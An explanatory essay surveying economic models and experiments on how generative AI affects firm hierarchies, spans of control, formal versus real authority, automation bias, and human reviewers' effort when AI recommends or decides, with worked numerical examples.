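An AI agent in these models either solves a problem or passes it on. Real systems also give wrong answers that look right, and *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) builds its model around this. It assumes that the firm has a person check everything the AI does, which rules out algorithmic execution.

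Suppose AI does the easiest problems, a share r of the total, in place of workers. The workers do the rest, check the AI's answers and redo the wrong ones. To check an answer they need to know enough to have solved the problem themselves. In one of Xu and colleagues' numerical settings, checking takes 0.4 of the time that doing the work takes, and redoing it takes 0.8. If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, each problem requires

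(1 − r) + (0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8) × r = 1 − 0.52r

units of a worker's time. The firm then chooses how knowledgeable its workers should be, weighing their higher pay against the cost of experts. For every 100 problems, this gives:

| Share done by AI | Share of problems workers can solve | Workers | Experts | Workers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 100 | 30 | 3.37 |
| 40% | 51% | 79 | 24 | 3.25 |
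| 80% | 80% | 58 | 10 | 5.84 |

At first the firm sheds workers slightly faster than experts, so the span of control narrows. Later, workers have to know so much to check the AI that they rarely need an expert, and the span widens quickly. The initial narrowing is only about 4 per cent in this example, so it would be easy to miss in data from real firms.

More reliable AI can lead a firm to want more knowledgeable workers. When the AI makes fewer errors, the firm has less work to redo and needs fewer workers, so hiring knowledgeable ones costs it less.

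The firm could also use AI to extend what workers can do, to answer their questions in place of an expert, or to help experts answer faster. All three uses let it hire less knowledgeable workers, whereas AI that does the workers' tasks makes it hire more knowledgeable ones. The span of control still narrows before it widens, because less knowledgeable workers ask more questions and keep experts busy until the AI is good enough to take over much of that work. Xu and colleagues warn firms against removing senior staff early, since this could create a bottleneck just when the firm most needs people to handle exceptions.

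Much of this depends on the rule that people check all of the AI's work. In the example above, the span returns to its original level only once AI handles nearly 60 per cent of the problems. Under the same equations, if the AI made no errors and needed no checking, the span would return to that level at about 32 per cent. A firm that can safely let software act without approval might therefore flatten at a much lower level of AI use than one that can't.

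### What has to be true for firms to flatten

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that gives each task to whichever person or AI agent costs least, after allowing for the risk of errors, legal trouble and damage to its reputation. In this model, AI does not increase the number of management layers that minimises the firm's costs, provided that a firm with more layers than would be best with only human staff can always remove one without raising its costs.

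Under this condition, AI cannot increase the best number of layers, but it may leave that number unchanged. If a firm does remove a layer and keeps the same number of front-line positions, its managers need more subordinates each. For example, three levels of managers with ten subordinates each can direct 1,000 front-line workers, but with two levels each manager needs about 32. Whether managers could cope with that many depends on how often their subordinates need help, which Garicano's model includes and this one leaves out.

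Banerjee and colleagues find that middle managers, whom people often expect to be replaced first, are the most exposed only under a particular pattern of costs and feasibility. Roughly, the savings from replacing a manager have to outweigh the growing difficulty of doing so up to some middle level, but not above it. They also say their model is not a theory of how authority moves, since a firm could give an AI agent a manager's tasks and leave the final decision with a person.

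Authority might also leave the firm. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) starts from the economist Oliver Williamson's theory that a hierarchy loses some control at every layer. If 90 per cent of an instruction's intent survives each layer, 66 per cent survives four layers. If AI monitoring and reporting raised the share surviving each layer to 98 per cent, 92 per cent would survive four. Managers could also supervise more people, so firms could grow larger and even add layers.

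Klein and Wieczorek expect this where knowledge is stable, as in logistics, manufacturing and routine transactions. But in law, medicine and software, a firm has to keep updating its tools and procedures. An outside specialist can spread the cost of updating over hundreds of clients, and AI makes it cheaper to find such specialists, connect to their systems and check their work. Firms in these fields would therefore break up into smaller ones. The retailer might keep its refund rules in-house but buy fraud detection from a company that follows new scams every day.

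This distinction is useful, although most industries contain both kinds of knowledge. The forecast also assumes that checking suppliers' work doesn't get much harder as their number grows. If one supplier's mistake can spoil another's work, a large firm that does everything itself may still be cheaper. Klein and Wieczorek offer testable predictions but no data from firms, and they disclose that they founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for businesses of this kind.

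### Who takes charge within a team

AI may change who controls a piece of work even if the organisation chart stays the same. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal and colleagues imagine a team in which one person is better at spotting chances to improve something and another is better at judging what to do with the results. Either could be in charge of carrying out the improvements.

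Suppose a clerk at the retailer keeps spotting ways to reduce breakages, and a finance manager is better at getting value from them. The clerk has to report every idea if the finance manager is in charge, but only the ideas that work if the clerk is in charge. With ten ideas and a 30 per cent success rate, putting the clerk in charge reduces the messages to the finance manager from ten to three. If better tools raise the success rate to 90 per cent, it reduces them only from ten to nine.

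Better tools also reduce differences in how well people can carry out the work. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that control may therefore start with the most skilled implementer, move to the person with the best judgement, and perhaps move again once success is nearly certain and small differences in cost determine who has control. In journalism, their example, desktop publishing shifted control from typesetters to editors, and modern publishing systems let many writers handle the whole process themselves.

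This sequence is only a possibility. In the example that Agrawal and colleagues solve in full, the quality of the tool does not affect who should be in charge. They do cite some evidence for the middle step, however. Teodoridis (2018) studied what happened when Microsoft's Kinect sensor gave researchers cheap machine vision. Specialists in machine vision published less, while generalists who could see new uses for it benefited more.

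### Evidence from jobs

So far, AI seems to have reduced junior jobs more than senior ones. Xu and colleagues cite two large studies from 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that early-career employment fell by about 13 per cent after 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while senior employment in those occupations held steady or rose. The fall came mainly where AI automates tasks, and was much smaller where it assists people. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at firms that had adopted generative AI fell by 9 to 10 per cent within six quarters, while senior employment barely changed. Junior employment fell mostly because these firms hired fewer people.

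Evidence from job advertisements is consistent with this. Ide and Talamàs cite Berger and colleagues (2024), who found that firms advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive positions after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

This is roughly what the models predict for AI that can do junior work but can't yet replace experts. If a firm with 60 junior and 20 senior employees loses a tenth of its juniors, its ratio of juniors to seniors falls from 3 to 2.7. On this measure, firms have become slightly more top-heavy, not flatter. However, some senior employees may manage nobody, so the ratio is only a rough guide to spans of control. The AI agents of late 2026 are far more capable than the tools in use when these figures were collected, and some firms may already have reached the stage at which spans widen.

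Reports of firms cutting middle managers aren't conclusive either. Banerjee and colleagues discuss one from the workforce data company Revelio Labs (2023) and point out that growth, restructuring, the state of the economy or other technologies could also explain such cuts. A survey of managers, similar to the one Bloom and colleagues ran in 2006, would provide better evidence. It would ask managers in firms with and without AI agents how many people and agents report to them and what they can decide alone.

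## Being trusted, being entitled to decide, and actually deciding

A manager who approves whatever the software recommends might still truthfully tell a survey that they decide every refund. That answer would describe the manager's formal authority, but real authority may lie with the software. Someone with no right to decide can also influence the outcome because other people trust their judgement. That influence comes from cognitive authority, the standing of a person or system whose reasoning others accept.

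### Cognitive authority

The term "cognitive authority" comes from *Second-Hand Knowledge*, a 1983 book by the American librarian and philosopher Patrick Wilson. People learn most of what they know from others, so they have to work out whom to believe. Wilson defined cognitive authority as "influence on one's thoughts that one would consciously recognize as proper". White's *Patrick Wilson* explains that Wilson wanted to distinguish this influence from administrative authority, the power to make people do things. Rieh's *Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information* (2010) describes the same difference as being "an authority" on a subject and being "in authority" over other people. Expertise in tax law, for example, doesn't give someone the power to order others to pay tax.

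People grant someone cognitive authority for reasons that include the person's occupation, qualifications, reputation and past results, and how plausible their views sound. *Cognitive Authority, Expertise, and the Conspiracist Mindset* (Blechinger, 2023) takes this list from Wilson's book. White thinks success at relevant tasks is probably the best test.

Software can have cognitive authority. If a model has predicted false refund claims accurately for two years, a clerk has good reason to believe its next prediction. A chatbot can also gain cognitive authority just by sounding plausible, but that is much weaker evidence than a record of accuracy, because a fluent answer may be wrong. Cognitive authority is also limited to particular subjects. The model's record on false claims is no reason to trust it about how lenient the retailer should be with loyal customers.

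### Formal and real authority

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). Aghion and Tirole point out that people with formal authority in companies often lack real authority. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

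Aghion and Tirole explain this by looking at who has the information. Suppose a boss must choose among several projects that look the same until somebody investigates them, and some would do serious damage. A subordinate investigates and recommends one. If the boss has also investigated, they can pick the project they like best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If not, the boss can only approve the recommendation, choose blindly or do nothing. Approving is the best of these as long as the subordinate wants roughly what the boss wants. The subordinate then has real authority, although the boss still has formal authority.

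For example, suppose the boss learns enough to choose in 20 per cent of cases and the subordinate does in 90 per cent. The boss decides 20 per cent of cases, the subordinate decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, and nothing happens in the remaining 8 per cent. The paperwork would still have the boss's signature on every decision, including those the subordinate made.

The same reasoning applies when the subordinate is a program. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates may recommend projects that help their careers or save them effort. A program has no such interests, but its designers may have given it an aim that differs from the manager's. A refund program that minimises this month's payouts might recommend refusals that drive away the retailer's good customers, and a manager who doesn't investigate would keep approving those refusals.

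Cognitive, formal and real authority can occur in almost any combination:

| Situation | Whose judgement do people trust? | Who has the right to decide? | Who actually decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager consults a respected fraud expert, studies the evidence and disagrees | The expert's | The manager | The manager |
| A manager trusts a program and approves everything it recommends | The program's | The manager | The program |
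| Staff distrust a scheduling program, but their manager makes them follow it | Not the program's | The manager | The program, unless the manager steps in |

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, discuss situations like the last one, in which employees have to follow a system they distrust. They also describe the reverse, in which employees trust a system's advice but don't accept that it has the right to decide what they do. Asking staff whether they trust the software therefore can't establish how much authority it has.

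### Three hard cases

A recruiter may receive 400 applications but see only the ten that software has shortlisted. The recruiter reads those ten carefully and has real authority to choose among them, but the software has already rejected the other 390 applicants. Even a recruiter who distrusts the ranking can't hire someone they never see. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) makes a similar point about research teams, where whoever controls which hypotheses or evidence others see can shape a decision without any right to approve it.

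How much authority the recruiter has lost depends on who the 390 rejected applicants are. The recruiter could find out by reading 20 of their applications, chosen at random. If they wouldn't have interviewed any of the 20, the shortlist probably made little difference. If they would have interviewed four, the software may have kept about 78 promising applicants from them.

A manager who approves 500 recommendations in 400 working minutes a day has 48 seconds for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, they can check 100 cases and must approve the other 400 without knowing whether the recommendations are right. Aghion and Tirole call this overload, and they expect an overloaded boss to lose effective control and approve many poor projects.

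The manager can still keep some control by choosing the right 100 cases. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping, where the boss approves because they lack information, from a deliberate policy of intervening only in important matters. If the 100 largest cases account for most of the money, a manager who checks them has real authority over most of it. But if the manager uses the software's risk scores to pick the 100, they will never see a case that the software wrongly scores as safe.

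The last case is an official who may override a benefits recommendation but must write a justification each time. Suppose each justification takes 20 minutes and the official disagrees with ten recommendations a day. Overriding all ten would take 200 minutes, nearly half the working day. The official will probably override the two or three that would do serious harm and accept the rest.

Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement, which they call contingent delegation. A subordinate can start a project without approval, and the boss can stop it later, but at some loss. The boss therefore stops it only if letting it continue would be worse. By the same reasoning, the official has real authority over the software's serious errors but not its minor ones. Besides taking time, an override may expose the official to blame, because their name is on the justification if it turns out badly, whereas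 nobody asks why they agreed with the software.

### What would show that a person really decides

To have real authority, a person needs time, independent information and the power to refuse. Time is the easiest to measure, since an organisation can compare how long reviewers spend on a case with how long a proper check takes.

Independent information is information that didn't come from the program whose recommendation the person is reviewing. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors and outside thesis examiners, who usually have to approve a document if they become involved only after it is finished. A reviewer who sees only a program's summary is in much the same position. Explanations from the program may not solve this problem, since Zheng and colleagues note that explanations and confidence scores haven't reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

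The power to refuse has to exist in practice as well as in the rules. Zheng and colleagues consider human approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or escalate it. A clerk who misses a daily target whenever they stop to investigate has little power to refuse, even if the rules allow it.

A person could be trusted and entitled to decide, and still approve everything without thinking. To find out whether they actually decide, an organisation has to ask whether decisions would have been different without them, and in particular whether they would have stopped a wrong recommendation from the software.

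The override rate, the share of recommendations that people replace, can't answer this question. Suppose reviewers at two firms each see 500 recommendations a day and override five. At one firm, the software makes five mistakes and the reviewer catches all of them. At the other, it makes 50 mistakes and the reviewer catches five. If reviewers never reject a correct recommendation, then

override rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of wrong ones caught

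which is 1% × 100% = 1% at one firm and 10% × 10% = 1% at the other. A low override rate fits both an excellent algorithm and an inattentive reviewer. A high rate doesn't prove that the reviewer is attentive either, because they may be rejecting good recommendations.

There are at least two ways to tell the firms apart. Someone who hasn't seen the recommendations could make a fresh decision on each case in a random sample of approved cases, to estimate how many mistakes got through. Or the firm could plant some wrong recommendations, count how many the reviewer catches, and correct the rest before they take effect.

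### How readily people defer

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the software didn't flag it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured errors of commission by planting wrong answers. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

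In the main experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each question, the chatbot randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

People working alone answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was right, but only 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. Their average confidence was also higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

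The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how often the chatbot changed somebody's answer. People working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, so many of those who followed a wrong answer from the chatbot might have given it anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. But it includes questions where people didn't consult the chatbot, so the effect was probably larger on the questions where they did.

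Shaw and Nave then tested whether a time limit of 30 seconds per question would make people defer more. The limit reduced accuracy, but there was no clear sign that it made people more likely to follow wrong answers. They followed 72 per cent of them with the limit and 75 per cent without it. This suggests that more time alone might not make the manager with 500 recommendations question the software.

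Money and feedback helped more. In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They overrode 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for other participants. The same people received both the money and the feedback, so it is unclear which mattered more. Even this group followed most of the wrong answers, and workplaces can rarely give such quick feedback. A bank, for instance, doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

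Shaw and Nave call what they found "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a specific task but keeps thinking about the problem, as when an accountant uses a calculator. They also consider it broader than automation bias, because people stop deliberating altogether. The experiments don't quite establish that people stop deliberating, since the data were mainly participants' answers rather than their thoughts. Some participants may have considered the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing.

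Shaw and Nave suggest that people sometimes defer to software without noticing. If so, software can have real authority without cognitive authority in Wilson's sense. Wilson's definition requires people to recognise the influence and think it proper, and people who believe they worked out the answer themselves do neither.

Deferring can still be sensible. In the main experiment, people with the chatbot answered about 51 per cent of questions correctly on average, slightly more than people working alone, even though it was wrong about half the time. If people had responded to its right and wrong answers in the same way whatever the mix, access would have helped as long as the chatbot was right a share q of the time, where

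71.0 × q + 31.5 × (1 − q) > 45.8

This holds when q is above about 36 per cent. A firm could therefore get better decisions on average from people who defer to good software. But if it employs those people to catch the software's mistakes, it is paying for a check that often doesn't work.

### When people reject software instead

Other research finds that people trust algorithms too little. People may discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a few errors (Dietvorst et al., 2015, cited in Yasseri et al.). Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In the opposite pattern, algorithm appreciation, people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, particularly for analysis and prediction (Logg et al., 2019, cited in Yasseri et al.).

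According to Yasseri and colleagues, people generally accept AI more readily for calculation and prediction than for healthcare, criminal justice or moral questions, partly because they think it lacks qualities such as empathy and moral understanding. They may also judge AI by its apparent identity and by whether they like the result. Cui and Yasseri (2026) studied teams under managers described as human or AI and as male, female or of unspecified gender. Participants who didn't receive an award judged female AI managers especially harshly.

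These results are easier to reconcile with automation bias if we separate choosing to use an algorithm from responding to its advice. A patient may prefer a human doctor, while the doctor follows a program's recommendation without checking it. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with the time limit, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never. These 170 trusted AI less than the others did, and their accuracy didn't depend much on whether the chatbot was right. Among people who consulted it more often and had no time limit, accuracy was 80 per cent when the chatbot was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The same workforce can therefore include some people who avoid an algorithm and others who defer to it heavily, and an average across them would show neither pattern.

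People who never see the software make mistakes have little reason to doubt it and are likely to defer to it, and those who do see mistakes may start to reject good advice too. But when Shaw and Nave gave participants feedback and money, they overrode more wrong answers and also followed slightly more of the right ones, 92 per cent compared with 88 per cent. The participants became more selective, perhaps because they could check an answer by working through the question. Somebody who learns that a hiring program makes mistakes, but can't tell which recommendations are wrong, may only be able to trust all of them less.

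### Ranking, defaults and framing

Even an attentive reviewer who keeps the right to decide can lose real authority to whoever arranges the options. A ranking affects which options a busy person reads. A default takes effect if they do nothing. Framing changes which considerations they have in mind, as when a program describes the same plan as "saving £1 million" or "cutting 20 jobs".

Yasseri and colleagues give the example of AI that recommends how to divide work among staff. Under one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. Under another, the recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify any override. The software is equally capable in both cases but has much more influence in the second.

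Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that software can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign the decision. Some of this authority may belong to the software's vendor, because vendors train their models to favour certain values, such as safety and honesty, which limits what the models will recommend. A firm that buys access to a model can change the model's instructions, but usually not its training. Park calls the recommendations that remain possible the "behavioural feasible set".

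Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the model has to recommend either continuing production while monitoring it or halting to find the source. Each model answered 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as a warning that the company would probably go bankrupt within months. Park counted how often pressure reversed a model's usual preference for the option that fitted the vendor's values:

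| Model | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before training on instructions and values | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1, after that training | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The totals differ because Park counted only dilemmas in which the model preferred that option under neutral wording. Neither GPT nor Claude reversed its recommendation in any dilemma about physical safety or honesty.

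Park also calculates how far a model's behaviour has to shift before it reverses. If the model recommends an option with probability p under neutral wording, the smallest shift that makes the two options equally likely is

½ ln(0.5 / p) + ½ ln(0.5 / (1 − p))

The required shift is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is 0.51 when p is 0.9, 1.61 when p is 0.99 and 2.76 when p is 0.999, so a model that almost always gives the same recommendation is much harder to shift than one that only leans towards it. Firms can't observe how large a shift the vendor's training permits, so they have to test the model on their own decisions.

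A low reversal rate is ambiguous in the same way as a low override rate. The model may be too rigid to respond to the firm's circumstances, or it may have taken them into account and still recommended that the factory halt production. Park concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem, but the experiments used deliberately simple prompts, so a detailed account of a firm's situation might have had more effect. The experiments also used small models that newer systems have overtaken.

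In another experiment, which bears more directly on ranking, Park had the two versions of Llama rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability by priority in eight business decisions. Before the training, the model put shareholders first 69 per cent of the time and customers 8 per cent. Afterwards, it put shareholders first 28 per cent of the time and customers 42 per cent. The training mostly changed whom the model favoured, and its priorities remained almost as far from equal weighting as before.

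No people took part in these experiments, so the results don't show whether managers would adopt the model's priorities. A firm could test this by randomly changing the order of the options, or the default, in some cases. If managers' choices change too, whoever normally sets the order or the default has some of the real authority.

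## How giving the machine authority changes human effort

How hard people look into a case depends partly on whether they think their work will affect the outcome. An organisation that gives software the final say may therefore get less effort from the staff who work alongside it. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, studied this problem by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority so that the boss has an AI to investigate the options.

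### The model

Suppose a haulage firm has to choose a route for a lorry. The firm wants the cheapest route, while the driver, who is the human subordinate, would rather pass through a friend's town at lunchtime. The firm's favourite route is worth B to the firm and βb to the driver. The driver's favourite is worth b to the driver and αB to the firm. The alignment parameters α and β lie between 0 and 1, and give the value each side gets from the other's favourite as a share of what it gets from its own. If α is 1, the firm gains as much from the driver's favourite as from its own. Some other routes would be disastrous for both, so neither side will choose blindly, and cancelling the trip is worth 0.

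At first nobody knows which route is which. The firm decides whether the driver or the AI has the final say. The driver then chooses an effort level e, which is also the driver's chance of finding out which route is which. This effort puts a burden g(e) on the driver, which rises more and more steeply as e increases. The AI finds out with probability E, at no extra cost. Whichever of the two lacks the final say then reports what it has found, and the other chooses the route.

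| | If the human decides | If the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation gets | eαB + (1 − e)EB | EB + (1 − E)eαB |
| The human subordinate gets | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |

A driver with the final say picks the lunch route if they have found it, and otherwise follows the AI's recommendation if there is one. An AI with the final say picks the route the firm prefers whenever it can, which is in a fraction E of cases, so the driver's work matters only in the remaining 1 − E.

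The driver keeps trying harder until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in. Differentiating the driver's payoffs with respect to e gives

(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e) if the human decides

(1 − E)b = g′(e) if the AI decides

The left-hand side is what the driver gains by finding the routes. A driver with the final say gets b instead of the AI's choice, which is worth Eβb on average, so the gain is (1 − Eβ)b. A driver without the final say gains b only when the AI has failed, so the average gain is (1 − E)b. Since β is at most 1, the gain is at least as large for the driver with the final say, and people try at least as hard when they have it. If E is 0.8 and β is 0.5, finding the routes is worth 0.6b to a driver who decides and 0.2b to one who doesn't. In both cases, effort falls as the AI improves, and Athey and colleagues describe people who stop trying as falling "asleep at the wheel".

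### A worked example

Let g(e) = e²/2, so that g′(e) = e, and set B, b and α to 1. If the AI decides, effort is 1 − E and the organisation gets E + (1 − E)².

| AI's chance of finding the right choice (E) | Human effort | Organisation gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 |

A mediocre AI can therefore be worse than no AI. At E = 0.5, the driver tries half as hard, and the AI has already found half of what the driver still finds.

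These numbers are for a driver who never fails when working alone, which favours the human. If b is 0.8 instead, the driver alone succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and an AI with the final say does harm only if E is below 0.75. If b is 0.5 or less, any AI helps. The warning about mediocre AI therefore applies to staff who do well without it.

Now return to b = 1 and let the human decide, with β and E both at 0.5. Effort is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the organisation gets 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. That beats the 0.75 it gets if the AI decides. To compare the arrangements in general, put the effort levels into the organisation's payoffs, keeping B and b at 1:

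AI decides: E + α(1 − E)²

Human decides: α(1 − Eβ) + βE²

The first minus the second is E × [1 − 2α + αβ + E(α − β)], so the organisation should give an imperfect AI the final say only if

1 − 2α + αβ + E(α − β) ≥ 0

When α = 1, the left-hand side becomes −(1 − β)(1 − E), which is never positive, so the organisation never gains by taking the decision away from the human. If α falls to 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, the left-hand side is 0.25. The organisation then gets 0.625 if the AI decides and 0.5 if the human does.

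The 2020 working paper contains a much shorter but incorrect test, which favours AI authority whenever αβ ≤ 1. Neither parameter can exceed 1, so this test would always favour the AI, including in the example where human authority wins by 0.875 to 0.75. The mistake comes from inverting a ratio of two effort levels, and it doesn't affect the payoffs or the effort conditions above. The journal version of Athey and colleagues' paper is open only to members and subscribers of the American Economic Association, and its public abstract doesn't include the test, so anyone using that version's formula would need to check it against the payoffs first.

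### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues distinguish four types of AI by asking who should have the final say and whether the organisation would want a more accurate, less biased AI if one were free.

| | AI decides | Human decides |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation wants a better AI | Replacement AI | Augmentation AI |
| The organisation wants a worse AI | Unreliable AI | Antagonistic AI |

Replacement AI is close to perfect, so the organisation has little reason to care whether people try. Augmentation AI is weaker and advises well-aligned people whose effort hardly depends on its quality. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives the example of a system that ranks loan applications but doesn't decide who gets a loan.

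Unreliable AI has the final say but fails often enough to keep people attentive. It is never the best choice in the example with g(e) = e²/2, where the organisation does best with either no AI or the most accurate one available. For unreliable AI to be best, attention must drop suddenly. Suppose α is 0.9 and a driver pays full attention if the AI leaves at least 20 per cent of cases open, but none otherwise. The organisation then gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 from an AI with E = 0.8, but only 0.95 from one with E = 0.95. It should keep the less reliable AI until it can get one with E above 0.98.

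Antagonistic AI leaves the decision with people but recommends things they dislike, so that they work harder to avoid ending up with its choice. Let α be 1, b be 0.8, and β and E both be 0.5. With an ordinary AI, effort is 0.6 and the organisation gets 0.8, the same as with no AI. Suppose instead that the AI's recommendations are worth nothing to the subordinate and 0.9 to the organisation, slightly less than before. Effort rises to 0.8 and the organisation gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.89.

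An antagonistic AI can be the fair party. In an example from Miller, hiring managers prefer people who look like them, and the firm trains an AI without that preference. The managers might then read every application to argue for their favourites. The firm gets more effort, but it may also get the biased hiring it wanted to avoid. If it lets the AI overrule the managers, they lose their motivation to make that effort.

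### Can an organisation pay for effort instead?

The organisation in this model can influence effort only by allocating authority and choosing the AI. If it could see effort, it could let the AI decide and pay people to keep investigating. Software can record how long a person spends on a case and what they click, but a person can look at a case without thinking about it.

Counting how often people reject the AI's advice doesn't show how well they judge it. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied on AI less when their use of it was visible. But they spent no longer on the recommendations, and they did about as well as if some of the AI's advice had been overridden at random. The paper concludes that they had become no better at knowing when to rely on it.

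Paying for results has a different problem, which is that keeping people vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Suppose a clerk values the effort of checking a refund claim at 50p, and the retailer pays a bonus for every claim that ends up correct. The check changes the result only when the program is wrong. If the program is wrong on 10 per cent of claims, the bonus has to be at least 50p / 0.1 = £5 to make checking worthwhile. If it is wrong on 1 per cent, the bonus has to be at least £50, which is more than the kettle cost, and the retailer pays it on nearly every claim.

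The retailer could instead pay £50 only when a clerk catches a mistake. That would cost 50p a claim on average, however rare mistakes become. But the retailer has to know there was a mistake, and a clerk might check for weeks without earning anything. Planting wrong recommendations helps with both problems, since the retailer knows where they are and can make them as common as it likes. Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests choosing AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which tasks to check.

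Even someone with the final say and every reason to be accurate may sensibly accept worse advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that a person gains by accepting the AI's answer if

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance − (cost of effort / stakes)

where the stakes are the difference to that person between being right and being wrong. Take a clerk who would be right 90 per cent of the time and a program that is right 85 per cent of the time. If the effort costs 10p and the stakes are £1, the clerk accepts, since 0.85 exceeds 0.80. If the stakes are £4, the threshold rises to 0.875 and the clerk does the work.

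### Do people respond this way?

In the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and pick candidates with enough mathematical ability for a software job. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked alone, while the rest had advice from one of three AIs and knew roughly how accurate it was. The table covers the last 32 applications, after a practice period.

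| Advice | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 |
| AI right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 |
| AI right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 |
| AI right more than 99% of the time | 84.8% | 19 |

This experiment is weak evidence that better AI makes people decide worse, though people often cite it as proof. The one-point gap between the 75 per cent AI and the 85 per cent AI could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted how confident recruiters were, the gap was borderline significant.

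The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite fit the theory. Athey and colleagues' model predicts the most effort when there is no AI. The recruiters spent longest with the weaker AI, and about as long with the better one as with none. Perhaps they were checking doubtful advice against the application, which recruiters without advice don't have to do.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same figures. The better AI would have scored 85 per cent alone, but the recruiters who used it scored about 74. They lowered the score by overriding good advice, so in this task they were, if anything, too vigilant. Even recruiters with a nearly perfect AI reached only 84.8 per cent. Collins also points out that the two imperfect AIs were described differently to recruiters, one as having performed "very well" and the other "well", so it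 is hard to say whether the recruiters were reacting to the accuracy figures or to the wording.

A larger experiment found that AI reduced effort, but not by enough to matter much. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked people to judge whether factual statements were true, with a small payment for each correct answer. Participants could search the web, and were sometimes shown the probability that a statement was true, as estimated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Seeing the estimate cut effort by roughly a tenth, on measures such as time spent and use of outside sources. Participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100 per cent chance of being true than when it gave it a 50 per cent chance.

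Accuracy still rose from 68.9 to 72.3 per cent when participants saw the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the chance that participants' own information, without the AI's, pointed to the right answer. The loss of effort reduced that chance by only about 0.1 percentage points overall, but by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated as probably false. They conclude that hiding the AI's estimate to make people work harder would have been a mistake here. This may not hold for jobs in which a few more minutes of investigation would turn up decisive evidence.

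People had the final say in both experiments, so the results show only how effort changes when the AI's advice changes, which is half of the model. There is less direct evidence for the other half, that people try less because the AI decides.

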